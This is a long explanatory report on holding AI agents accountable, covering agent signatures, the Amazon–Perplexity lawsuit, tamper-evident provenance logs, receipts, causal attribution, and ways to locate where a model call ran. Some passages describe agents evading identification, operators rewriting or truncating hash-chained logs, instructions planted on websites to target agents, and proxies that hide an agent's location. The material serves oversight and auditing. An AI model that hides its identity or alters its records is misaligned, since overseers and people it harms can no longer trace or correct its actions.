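OpenAI already signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Google is experimenting with signatures for an agent of its own, according to the online guide *web-bot-auth*. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve. If the distributor in Osaka is a customer of one of these services, it may be able to use the system without writing any software.

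But Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature. The standard is also late. The working group was due to submit its specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, according to the guide, but the main document was still a working draft in September. Companies that sign requests today use versions that may change. Some still send the web address of their key list in an older format, which the draft allows services to accept.

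A list of companies doesn't show what share of agents identify themselves. A website can easily count its signed requests, but to work out a percentage it would also have to count the agents that don't sign, and many of those look like ordinary people using a browser. Any published figure will therefore be too high if the people who produced it missed many unsigned agents. Studies of agents' documentation avoid this problem, but they count products rather than visits, so a popular agent that never signs would count the same as one that hardly anybody uses.

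### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over whether an agent must identify itself is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its users. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and confine them to the public parts of its website. An agent that obeyed both rules could compare prices but couldn't buy anything through a customer's account.

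Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not be allowed in the store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law. It alleged that it could not distinguish the assistant's activity from a human customer's. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if the customers had.

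The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, disagreed and cancelled the injunction on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It held that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claim, because the users operate the assistant and Perplexity does not itself access their accounts. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, said the conclusion was legally and technically right.

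The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. Its brief argued that the ruling leaves it very uncertain when the company behind an agent is responsible for the agent's actions, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The assistant needs instructions from both Perplexity's servers and the user, so the facts partly support both the view that Perplexity controls it and the view that the user does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

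Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The filing returned the dispute to the lower court, which had yet to rule on the new claims.

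The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it wrote that the assistant can't see passwords, which stay in secure storage. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without its cooperation, but a small distributor might not have been able to.

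The appeals court's preliminary ruling covered only who accesses an account under one hacking law. It did not decide whether agents have a general duty to identify themselves. A website's terms can still require them to do so, and Amazon is now arguing that customers who send unauthorised agents break a contract. If other courts adopt the ruling's reasoning, people who trace an agent's action in the United States may find that the user is the first to face liability, so an identifier that names only the company behind the agent would omit a person they need to find.

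### Privacy and the power to exclude

Services that recognise the same identifier could compare what they know about the agent's user, as they could with tokens. Chan and colleagues liken this risk to that of cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. Advertisers or political campaigns could try to influence the agent, and services could rank users by their agents' records and turn some away unfairly. In a later paper, Chan and colleagues add that attackers could look for the agents of wealthy or important people and plant instructions on websites the agents often visit.

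The Web Bot Auth draft reduces the risk by identifying companies and roles instead of individuals. Its privacy guidance warns against keys tied to a particular person and against unnecessary permanent identifiers. How well this works depends on how many people share an identifier. If the Dublin operator has 10,000 users, its web address reveals little about the manager in Lisbon. If someone runs a personal agent from her own domain, every signed request points to her. A different pseudonym for each service would protect her better, but would create the extra work for victims described above.

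Small developers can afford to sign requests, because signing takes only a pair of keys and a web page. A reserved block of IP addresses, the older way to be recognisable, is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. The 2024 paper nevertheless raises the concern that people who run their own agents could be locked out of services or forced to use a large company's agent. It suggests a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. Such a service would give everyone an identifier but not a good reputation, so a website that admits only agents from a short list would still turn away validly signed requests from an unknown developer. A register would also have to accept private individuals, because one limited to companies would exclude hobbyists.

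A few large firms could control which agents get access to websites. Cloudflare and Google employees wrote the draft, Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers, and Google is building agents that will need access to other companies' websites. The protocol has no central gatekeeper, since every website can fetch keys directly and set its own policy. However, busy website owners will probably accept their provider's default list, which would leave the provider to decide which agents to admit.

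The Amazon dispute shows why an agent's maker might not want to cooperate. Amazon asked for identification and had already told Perplexity that its products were unwelcome, so it would have blocked an agent that identified itself honestly. Amazon's stated reasons, such as the safety of customers' logins, deserve consideration, but it also has a commercial interest in customers using its own shopping pages. Makers would have less reason to hide their agents if identified agents did not automatically lose access. A law that requires agents to identify themselves could, for example, also limit a dominant website's freedom to refuse them.

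### Copied agents and owners who stay away

If an operator signs the requests of all 400 copies of an agent with one key, the distributor can't tell which copy it dealt with, just as with a shared OAuth client identifier. Meunier and Major advise giving two agents separate keys and key lists if they need to be told apart. An instance number like the one in the 2024 proposal, or the identifiers for running copies discussed with tokens, would narrow the search further. A copy that runs for three minutes can still have a useful ID if the operator keeps the record afterwards, as banks must keep their records for a set period.

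Unauthorised copying is a more serious problem. If the private key is stored with the agent's software, anyone who copies the software can sign as the operator. The operator can avoid this by keeping the key in a separate signing service, outside the agent's files, but would still have to protect access to that service. A stolen key, like a stolen token, can implicate an innocent owner, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as the only evidence.

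Some owners will not register. Meunier and Major write that their protocol is for honest clients, and nothing in it stops an agent from abandoning one web address and setting up another. Owners can also lend an identifier to someone else, or register a company with no assets to stand in for them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a rented machine gains nothing from having an identifier, so investigators need other methods for such agents.

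Services can give the remaining owners a reason to register by limiting what unidentified agents may do. The 2024 paper describes how this might work against telephone fraud. A user sets up an agent, which creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and investigators can follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and its user. The user could avoid this by choosing companies that don't issue IDs, so the telephone company would have to refuse automated callers without one. Chan and colleagues think that without IDs the police might still find the user through internet providers' records, but more slowly.

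Refusing unidentified agents is harder on an ordinary website, because the distributor can't reliably tell them from people. The draft stresses that a missing signature is not evidence either way, and the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human no longer work well. A strict rule against unidentified agents would therefore let many agents through and shut out some people.

It makes more sense to attach the requirement to an interface that only programs use. The distributor could offer an API for agents and require a signature there, while leaving its website open to everyone. Chan and colleagues call such a separate route an agent channel and suggest making it faster or more generous than the human one, to give agents a reason to prefer it. They warned in 2025 that this might be urgent, because agents would soon be able to use websites made for people, which would weaken the incentive.

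The requirement can also depend on what the agent is trying to do. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for uses such as large payments and contacting people, and proposes that agents without IDs keep some access. The distributor could let anyone look at its stock, allow visitors that sign their requests to send more of them per minute, and accept a large order only from an agent with a verified legal owner. If a small developer's agent has no verified owner, the distributor could take payment in advance, which would cover it against a false order even if it never learned who had sent the agent.

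## Provenance records that outsiders can check

Suppose an agent places a false order with the distributor in Osaka, and the distributor finds out who operates the agent. The distributor still has to rely on the operator's account of what the agent did. The operator may have changed its log after the order, or the log may not show how one step led to the next. A provenance record shows those connections by recording where each result came from and who was responsible for it. Outsiders also need a way to check that nobody has altered the record.

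### From a list of steps to a chain of origins

In the trace of the cancelled order, the lookup, the second model call and the cancellation all have the same parent, the manager's request. An investigator can see that they belong to one task, but not that the model picked from the list the lookup returned. PROV, a W3C standard from 2013, can record that connection. It describes past events in terms of entities (things, such as a message or a database row), activities (processes that use or produce entities) and agents (whoever is responsible for an activity, including people and companies). The manager is therefore an agent in PROV's sense.

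A simplified PROV record of the cancellation could look like this:

```
order 7743 (cancelled)  wasGeneratedBy     cancellation
cancellation            used               order 7743 (open), cancellation request
cancellation request    wasGeneratedBy     second model call
second model call       used               manager's instruction, order list
order list              wasGeneratedBy     lookup
lookup                  wasAssociatedWith  tool company in Virginia
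cancellation            wasAssociatedWith  ordering agent
ordering agent          actedOnBehalfOf    operator in Dublin
operator in Dublin      actedOnBehalfOf    manager in Lisbon
```

The order appears twice because PROV treats its open and cancelled states as separate entities. An investigator can start from the cancelled order and work back to the cancellation request, the model call that produced it, and the list and instruction the model was given. Investigators can also follow the links forwards. If the tool company discovered that its lookups had left out delivery addresses all morning, it could find every cancellation that relied on one of those lists.

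*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds special categories for prompts and model calls to PROV, which is older than today's AI agents. It represents each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and produces a response. The record attributes the response to the AI agent and links the call to the tool run that relied on it. It can also include which machine and processor a task ran on.

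They built this into Flowcept, an existing open-source program for collecting provenance. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool in their code and send model calls through a wrapper that copies the prompt and response. The test case came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which is developing a metal 3D printer controlled partly by an agent. For each layer of a part, a physics model scores the possible settings and the agent picks one. Its choice also informs the next layer, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers.

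The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitates the real one. They showed how the record could answer five kinds of question, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, and which later results a faulty decision affected. This makes a good case that the format can represent an agent's work. They didn't report how often the answers were right or how much recording slowed the work. Flowcept also gathers all records in a central database, which suits a laboratory but not four companies that don't share data.

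Even an accurate record can mislead readers about whether two entries concern the same thing. Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, points out that a system's software may not follow its owner's declared rule for what counts as the same thing. Suppose the supplier's database gave an order a new number every time someone amended it. The provenance record would show each number correctly, but one amended order would look like two, and an agent told to remove duplicates might cancel it. Case proposes comparing the declared rule with how the software actually groups records. This comparison flags software that splits one thing into several, but it would not necessarily flag an agent that treats separate things as one, as the agent in Lisbon did when it took a separate order for a duplicate.

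### Showing that nobody changed the record

A simple way to expose later changes is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use one in their open-source logging library. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word instead:

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1 + "GENESIS")
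hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)
```

Suppose the factory complains, and the operator in Dublin changes "Approval check; none required" in its log to "Approval check; manager approved". Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hash for that entry no longer matches. But the operator could also recalculate that hash and all the later ones in seconds, and the altered log would then pass this test. It could also delete the last few entries, because the shortened chain would still be valid, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. An outsider can detect either kind of tampering only by comparing the log with a hash that the operator handed over earlier. Ojewale and colleagues do suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping or transparency service.

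If the outsider holds only the latest hash, checking one entry against it requires every later entry too. An operator with a million entries from many customers won't want to hand those over. A Merkle tree avoids this:

1. The operator hashes each entry separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This is the root.
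3. It publishes the root or gives it to someone it doesn't control.
4. To prove later that an entry was in the tree, it hands over the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. The checker recalculates the root and compares it with the published one.

In a tree of eight entries, the proof for entry 7 needs three hashes from the operator: that of entry 8, that of the pair 5–6, and that of the first four entries. The checker does the rest:

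```
pair 7–8 = H(H(entry 7) + H(entry 8))
half 5–8 = H(pair 5–6 + pair 7–8)
root     = H(half 1–4 + half 5–8)
```

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 method. The factory's lawyer could check the proof on a phone without reading any other customer's entries. The operator can also delete the text of old conversations without breaking the proofs for the remaining entries, as long as it keeps the hashes.

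A transparency log is a public or shared tree of this kind that only grows. Its keeper signs each new root and can prove, with a similarly short list of hashes, that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The keeper could still cheat by showing different roots to different users, so users have to compare the roots they receive or have independent witnesses sign them.

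These measures protect an entry only once its root is outside the operator's control. An operator that publishes one root a day can alter that day's entries undetected until it publishes. It can also falsely record "manager approved" from the start, and the tree will preserve that entry unchanged. A gap in the sequence numbers may reveal a deleted entry, but the tree can't reveal an action that the operator never recorded, because there is no gap to find.

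### Receipts from the affected service

The supplier in Singapore can provide evidence that the operator cannot rewrite. When its database cancels order 7743, the supplier could return a signed receipt with the order number, the old and new status, the time, and a hash of the request it received. The operator would keep the receipt, and the supplier would keep a copy.

Someone who later compares the two sides' records can look for entries that appear in only one. If the supplier has issued a receipt and the operator has no matching tool call, the operator's log is incomplete or somebody else used the operator's login. If the operator's log shows a success but there's no receipt, the cancellation may never have happened. The hash also shows that the receipt came after the request, even if the supplier's clock is slow, because the supplier could not have signed a hash of the request before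 the request existed.

The tool company in the middle complicates this because it turns the operator's tool call into its own database request, which has a different hash. The tool company would have to issue its own receipt to the operator and include the supplier's. A genuine receipt can also be lost if the connection breaks before it arrives, so a missing receipt is a reason to ask the supplier but doesn't prove anything.

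A receipt proves what the supplier asserted at the time. If the supplier's software signs "cancelled" and the database then fails to save the change, the receipt is wrong. A receipt also doesn't prove who sent the request, unless the operator signed it and the supplier kept the signature. With both signatures, neither company could easily deny its part. They could still agree to destroy their records, which is one reason to store hashes of the records with a third party.

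Companies that won't share their logs can publish what Ojewale and colleagues call signed pointers. A pointer gives the log's location and the event's number, along with a few harmless details such as a model version or a hash. An auditor can use it to confirm that two companies' records belong together before anyone asks a court to open them. A hash can still reveal the original value if there are few possibilities. For example, there are only 10,000 four-digit order numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this.

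Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes building receipts into AGTP, a new protocol for agents. Every response would carry a signed record with the server's identity, the time, a hash of the request and the result. Each record an agent produces would also include the hash of its previous one, so that its actions form a single chain, and would link to an owner with a legal identity. Hood wants checkers to treat any break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. That seems too strict, because a crash can also lose a record. The check can also miss omissions, because an agent that skips a record can link the next one to the last one it kept, and the break shows only if someone else holds the missing record. AGTP is one person's proposal, not a standard. The June version of the draft was due to lapse on 3 December unless Hood renewed it.

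### Decisions made before the run

The operator's log shows that the cancellation needed no approval, but not who decided that. Somebody in Dublin chose, perhaps months earlier, to release an agent that cancels orders without asking, and the only record of that choice may be an email.

Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to cover such choices. Their trail runs from model selection through testing, release and later changes to prompts or settings. It also records people's approvals, exceptions to the usual rules, and formal statements, such as a statement that the company has a licence for its data. Each of these decisions has a named owner, a reason and a scope. A manager can enter one with a short command, and it goes into the same hash chain as the software's entries.

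For the cancelled order, the trail could show that a product manager waived the confirmation step in March for orders under a certain value, and that nobody reviewed the waiver when the agent started handling factory orders. Such an entry would matter a great deal in a negligence claim, and a company might prefer not to make it. The library is a proof of concept, and its makers explain its benefits with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool, so nobody yet knows how complete such trails would be.

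They also accept that their trails give "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". The trail can prove that the waiver came before the cancellation, but it can't show whether a confirmation would have prevented the cancellation.

### With and without the faulty step

The lookup in Virginia could have left out the delivery addresses, or it could have included them and the model ignored them. A log that omits the contents of the list would have the same entries in the same order either way, including the success messages. Hashing those entries can't distinguish the two cases, so a record of sequence alone can't establish whether the lookup caused the mistake.

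If the record includes the list and the list lacks the addresses, the lookup is an obvious possible cause. But the model might have picked the Vietnamese order even with the addresses. To find out, someone has to compare the run with one in which the lookup worked.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, build their theory of responsibility on this comparison. They argue that harm from agents often arises from a combination of parts that each passed a safety review, so inspecting the parts one at a time won't reveal who is responsible. In their view, nobody can assign responsibility without a measure of how much each party contributed. They define a party's causal contribution as

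contribution = P(harm, given the run as it happened) − P(harm, given the same run without that party's decisions)

where P stands for probability. "Without" means replacing the party's decisions with neutral ones while everything else stays the same, as far as that makes sense.

The invented figures below show how this would work for the cancelled order. The run ended in a shortage, so the first probability is 1. An investigator then changes one decision at a time and repeats the run many times.

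| Change | Party | Chance of the shortage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns delivery addresses | Tool company | 2% | 0.98 |
| The software asks the manager to confirm | Operator | 20% | 0.80 |
| The manager gives the order number | User | 0% | 1.00 |
| The model answers again from the same list | Model provider | 30% | 0.70 |

In the reruns with the addresses, the mistake almost disappears, which answers the question about the lookup. But the reruns don't show how to divide the blame. The contributions add up to 3.48 rather than 1, because any one of the four changes would probably have prevented the mistake. If we scale them to add up to 100%, the manager gets the largest share, 29%, although she only described the order instead of quoting its number.

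Hu and colleagues would count only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and assign the rest to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap. This may well clear the manager, but reruns can't determine what she should have foreseen, because that is a judgement about people. The figures also depend on what the investigator substitutes for each decision. If the investigator had given the model a correct answer instead of a second try, the provider's contribution would have been 1.00.

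This definition also has difficulty when either of two faults would have caused the harm alone. If a clerk in Singapore had deleted order 7743 by mistake that same afternoon, the factory would have run short even without the agent's mistake. Removing just one of the mistakes wouldn't have prevented the shortage, so both score zero and, under this definition, neither party contributed. Lawyers have long dealt with cases like this and don't normally excuse both parties.

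Hu and colleagues call their measure a theoretical anchor, since nobody can observe it directly. Their experiments instead test monitors trained to predict from the first steps of a run whether it will fail. On four sets of agent tasks, the monitors did much better than chance or a general language model with no training or examples for this job. On web tasks, an agent stuck in a loop of repeated clicks went on to fail about half the time. Such a warning could help an operator stop a run early, but it doesn't show what caused the failure, because the clicks may only be a sign that the agent had already gone wrong. In their worked example, Hu and colleagues attribute one warning sign, a badly chosen search query, to an add-on developer's failure to limit the add-on's searches. This attribution is an interpretation, and no experiment compares the run with one in which the developer had set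 limits.

The claim that responsibility requires measured causation is therefore too strong. The law can make an operator answer for its agent without any such measurement, and Hu and colleagues themselves allow a simpler version that only identifies the parties. Comparisons are still worth making where they are easy, starting with the second model call, which can be rerun without touching the supplier's database. If the operator kept the full input and settings, and the provider still offers the same model version, the operator could test the missing addresses in an afternoon.

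### The AUDIT session in San Francisco

These proposals are of limited use across borders unless companies record the same things in compatible ways. At the IETF, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have been trying to start a working group on this, called AUDIT. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a meeting in May. The IETF marked the request as declined on 6 July, but a "birds of a feather" session took place at its San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a topic has enough support and a clear enough scope for a working group.

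*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft from September, argues that ordinary logs leave out information an audit needs. A log typically records that a payment went through, but an audit should connect the payment to what the user wanted, whom she authorised, how that authority changed and what each agent did. In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and without linked records she can't tell which of them to blame or whom to ask for a refund.

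In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep records, joined by a shared context that travels with the requests. The context would add details of identity and authority to the trace number. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the records stored separately from the agent, because an agent's records about itself can't settle a dispute with a third party. Hardware attestation and a transparency log are optional. Their draft uses "receipt" differently, to mean the transparency log's confirmation that it has registered a record. The affected service's evidence is its own service record, which it could register in the same log.

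The proposed group would mostly combine existing standards. Kühlewind's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), sent to a mailing list in May, included plans for a guide to good practice and extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth. According to the meeting request, the only entirely new piece would be a common data model for the records. The September draft covers checking afterwards what happened, but not using the records to stop an agent during a run.

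The November session dealt with scope and did not allow presentations of particular solutions. Speakers had five minutes each for three uses: ordinary consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The agenda then scheduled half an hour of open discussion about the charter, followed by the questions that help the IETF decide whether to form a group. The outcome is still unclear. In a 1 December account of the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan mentions the session but not a decision.

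AUDIT's plan to record what users want would add to the privacy risk she sees in linking an agent's activities. An instruction to book a cheap flight can mention a medical condition and a job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer, and no company handling the booking needs to know all of it.

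## Finding the cloud region and country where a step ran

A provenance record can show that the second model call led to the cancellation without showing where that call ran. In the example of the cancelled order, we have so far assumed that it ran in Frankfurt. In practice, the operator in Dublin might know only that it sent the call to a Frankfurt region, and the provider may have processed it in another country.

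### Where a model call runs

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers AI models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. Customers can let Bedrock move their calls between regions, depending on capacity. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* includes a log entry for such a call. These are its main fields, with explanations added:

```
eventTime        2025-10-07T07:01:49Z
awsRegion        eu-central-2   (Zurich, where the customer sent the call)
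inferenceRegion  eu-south-2     (Spain, where AWS processed it)
```

An investigator who read only `awsRegion` would place this call in Switzerland, though it ran in Spain. The more useful field is `additionalEventData.inferenceRegion` in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls. CloudTrail shows the past 90 days, and customers have to arrange longer storage themselves. The log entries stay in the region the customer called, and AWS keeps the prompt and answer in Spain only in memory, so a search of the Spanish data centre the next day should find neither the text nor the log.

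Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI also offer worldwide processing alongside narrower options. At Anthropic, worldwide processing is the default, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*.

| Provider | Narrower options | Widest option | Record of where a call ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One region, or an area such as the EU | Any supported commercial region | `inferenceRegion` names the region |
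| Google Cloud | A country, the US or the EU, depending on the model | Any Google Cloud location | The type of address called |
| Microsoft | One region, or a US or EU zone | Any Azure region | The deployment type |
| Anthropic | The US | Any available area | `inference_geo`, either "us" or "global" |
| OpenAI | The US, Europe or the United Arab Emirates | No limit | The regional web address called |

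In the table, only AWS's record includes the region that served a worldwide call. According to an older version of Google Cloud's documentation, customers could neither control nor know where such a call went. A customer on OpenAI's forum, in *Data Residency & Latency Effect?*, reported that they found no serving location in the platform's logs, though one customer's search is weak evidence. Microsoft provides request counts by "Region", but only as totals per minute. An investigator would also have to ask Microsoft whether "Region" means the region that processed the calls or the one where the customer set up the model.

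Some of the narrower options cover a wider area than their names suggest. Google Cloud guarantees only that requests sent to its Iowa address, `us-central1`, are processed in the United States. Microsoft's EU zone covered nine countries in May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU, and Microsoft may add more without notice. Microsoft's documentation has described standard deployments as running in one region, but newer wording quoted by Timewell, a Japanese website, allows calls to move between regions in the same geography. OpenAI lets customers store data in ten areas but guarantees local processing in only three. If a customer picks Singapore, its data is stored there, but the model may run elsewhere.

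Wide routing is also cheaper. AWS and Anthropic charge roughly 10% more to keep calls in one area than to process them worldwide, and OpenAI charges 10% more to do so with its newer models.

A customer that needs to know the country can forbid options that let a call run in other countries. Anthropic's customers can limit a workspace to the United States, and any call that asks for worldwide processing then returns an error. Microsoft's customers can block a deployment type. On AWS, a rule that denies calls to a named region doesn't stop a worldwide call from running there. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that the permission check for a worldwide call gives the region as "unspecified", so the rule has to deny that value. If the operator can show that such a limit was in force on the day of the cancellation, an investigator may learn the country even without a record for the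 individual call, but would still be relying on the provider's word.

### Tools, database copies and content networks

A region setting for the model does not cover the agent's tools. Anthropic warns that connected services such as Slack run on their own computers, which may be outside the United States even when a customer has limited the model to that country. The operator in Dublin could keep every model call in Germany and still send the cancellation through Virginia.

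Even the provider's own work on one request can happen in several places. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits its location guarantee to work done on GPUs, the chips that run the model. Computers outside the chosen area may still extract text from an uploaded PDF or route the request.

Database steps are also hard to locate because companies often keep copies of a database in several cities. Suppose the supplier had its main database in Singapore and a copy in Tokyo. The lookup could read the Tokyo copy, while the cancellation would change the Singapore database first and the Tokyo copy a moment later. The tool company might use one address for both, in which case only the supplier's records would show which copy was used.

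Content networks have a similar effect on websites, because they keep copies of pages around the world and accept connections there on the website owner's behalf. When the ordering agent opens the Osaka distributor's website, it may connect only to a content network's machine in Dublin. Some model services also accept connections close to the customer. Google Cloud's worldwide addresses end the encrypted connection as near to the customer as possible, so the operator's network log may show a nearby machine that passes the request to another continent.

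### What an internet address shows

An IP address identifies a point where traffic enters or leaves a network. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses, and commercial databases estimate where the addresses are in use. The organisation is usually more useful to know than the estimated location. If the supplier looks up the address behind the login from Virginia, it may find that a cloud company holds it. That company could identify the customer that was using the address at the time of the login, if it kept the records.

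The estimated place is weaker evidence for several reasons:

- Many machines can share one exit to the internet, and the exit may be in a different region from the machine that did the work.
- A relay passes traffic on under its own address. The traffic in the July 2026 intrusion led to a rented sandbox in this way.
- A residential proxy sends traffic through a home internet connection, sometimes without the householder's knowledge, so an agent in a data centre can look like a family in Osaka.
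- A company can move a block of addresses to another country before the databases catch up.

When an agent connects through a relay or proxy, an investigator can get the correct location for the IP address from a database and still be wrong about where the agent ran. A database's published accuracy rate is therefore not the probability of finding the agent's country. The rate may also be based mostly on home and office connections, whereas many agents run in data centres.

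Locations that owners register themselves can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used internet measuring devices with published coordinates to locate a rented cloud machine. Of the 169 devices that responded, one (0.6%) had a registered location too far away to be physically consistent with the reply time it reported, which was under a millisecond. This error rate applies to registered devices, not commercial databases, and the check could catch only errors large enough to make the reported reply time physically impossible.

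### Measuring distance by delay

A tester can avoid location databases by sending a machine a message and timing the reply. Light in fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives

distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

If a tester in Frankfurt gets a reply after 12 ms, the machine is at most 1,200 km away. That rules out Lisbon, Virginia and Singapore, but it leaves all or part of 36 countries, counting Kosovo:

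- Germany and its nine neighbours
- the United Kingdom, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Spain and Italy
- Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Vatican City
- Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Ukraine, Belarus, Lithuania, Latvia and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad
- Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro, and the edges of Albania and Kosovo

A reply within 1 ms would leave Germany as the only possible country. Replies this fast are rare unless the machines are close together, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. AWS gives a typical delay of 7 ms between its Zurich and Frankfurt regions. If that is a round trip, the formula gives a maximum distance of 700 km, although the cities are about 300 km apart.

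More testers narrow the area, because the machine must be within range of all of them. If the same machine also answered a tester in Dublin within 3 ms, it would have to be in Ireland, the Isle of Man or part of the United Kingdom.

A machine can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem nearer than it is, because its signal can't travel faster than light. This holds only if the machine must receive the question before it can answer, so the tester includes a fresh random number that the answer must use. Without one, the machine could send its reply early, or somebody could replay an old reply. A fast enough reply can therefore prove to a tester in Frankfurt that the machine is not in Singapore, about 10,300 km away. A slow reply can't prove that the machine is outside Frankfurt, because a reply after 110 ms could come from Singapore or from a nearby machine that waited.

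The reply must also come from the machine that runs the model. A company that claims to run its model in Frankfurt could place another computer there to answer the tester while the model runs elsewhere. The random number alone doesn't prevent this, because that computer can read it too, so the machine running the model has to sign the number with a key that no other machine holds. The Frankfurt computer would then have to forward the number and wait for the signature, and the extra distance would lengthen the delay. If someone has copied the key to the Frankfurt computer, it can sign the number itself and avoid that delay.

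Timing ordinary model calls can't replace this test. A model typically takes seconds to answer, and the normal variation in that time hides the few extra milliseconds of a detour through another country.

### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation can supply the signature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes it as a way for modern AI chips to prove their identity with a unique key embedded in each chip. In many systems, the signed statement also covers the software on the machine. A simplified version has three parts:

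```
random number   sent by the tester, so nobody can reuse an old statement
software        hashes of the programs loaded on the machine
chip key        with a certificate from the chip maker
```

The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its private key. The tester checks the signature with the chip's public key, and the maker's certificate confirms that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. The tester then compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. The tester must rely on the maker to certify only genuine chips and on the hardware to protect the private key.

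None of this includes a country. The certificate and software hashes stay the same when the owner ships the chip abroad. A clock or time-zone setting wouldn't help, because whoever controls the machine can usually change it. The statement also doesn't cover a particular action by an agent unless the machine signs something that identifies the action, such as hashes of the request and answer. With those, the model provider could prove that an approved system chose order 7743, but an investigator would still have to find out where that system was.

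### Tests on cloud machines and AI chips

The study of the rented cloud machine combined a fingerprint of the chip with delay measurements and stored both in one certificate. Altering a recorded delay or reply would change the certificate's location value. The tests accepted the machine's true site and rejected 9 of 11 false data centre locations around the world. The measurements could not rule out the other two, so a dishonest cloud company could have claimed either. One machine and eleven alternatives are too few to estimate a general error rate.

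*GeoFINDR* (2025) reviews several earlier methods that try to estimate a distance instead of only setting an upper limit. One sends pings, short test messages, between servers in known places, fits a line to the delays and distances, and uses that line to convert a new delay into a distance. This estimate is more useful than the physical limit, but an unusual route or a deliberate wait can make it wrong. The paper notes that measurements from outside may reach only a proxy in front of the cloud, so its own method measures from inside the customer's rented machine. However, a customer with full control of that machine could falsify the measurements.

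Export controls, which some governments use to keep advanced chips out of certain countries, prompted much of the recent work on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports a rudimentary working prototype on the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing a system that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. A software update could add such a system to existing chips.

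Better protection for the identity key would take longer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device for AI chips that would make the key much harder to extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a device that sits beside the chip would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. New chips with stronger security would probably take at least two years.

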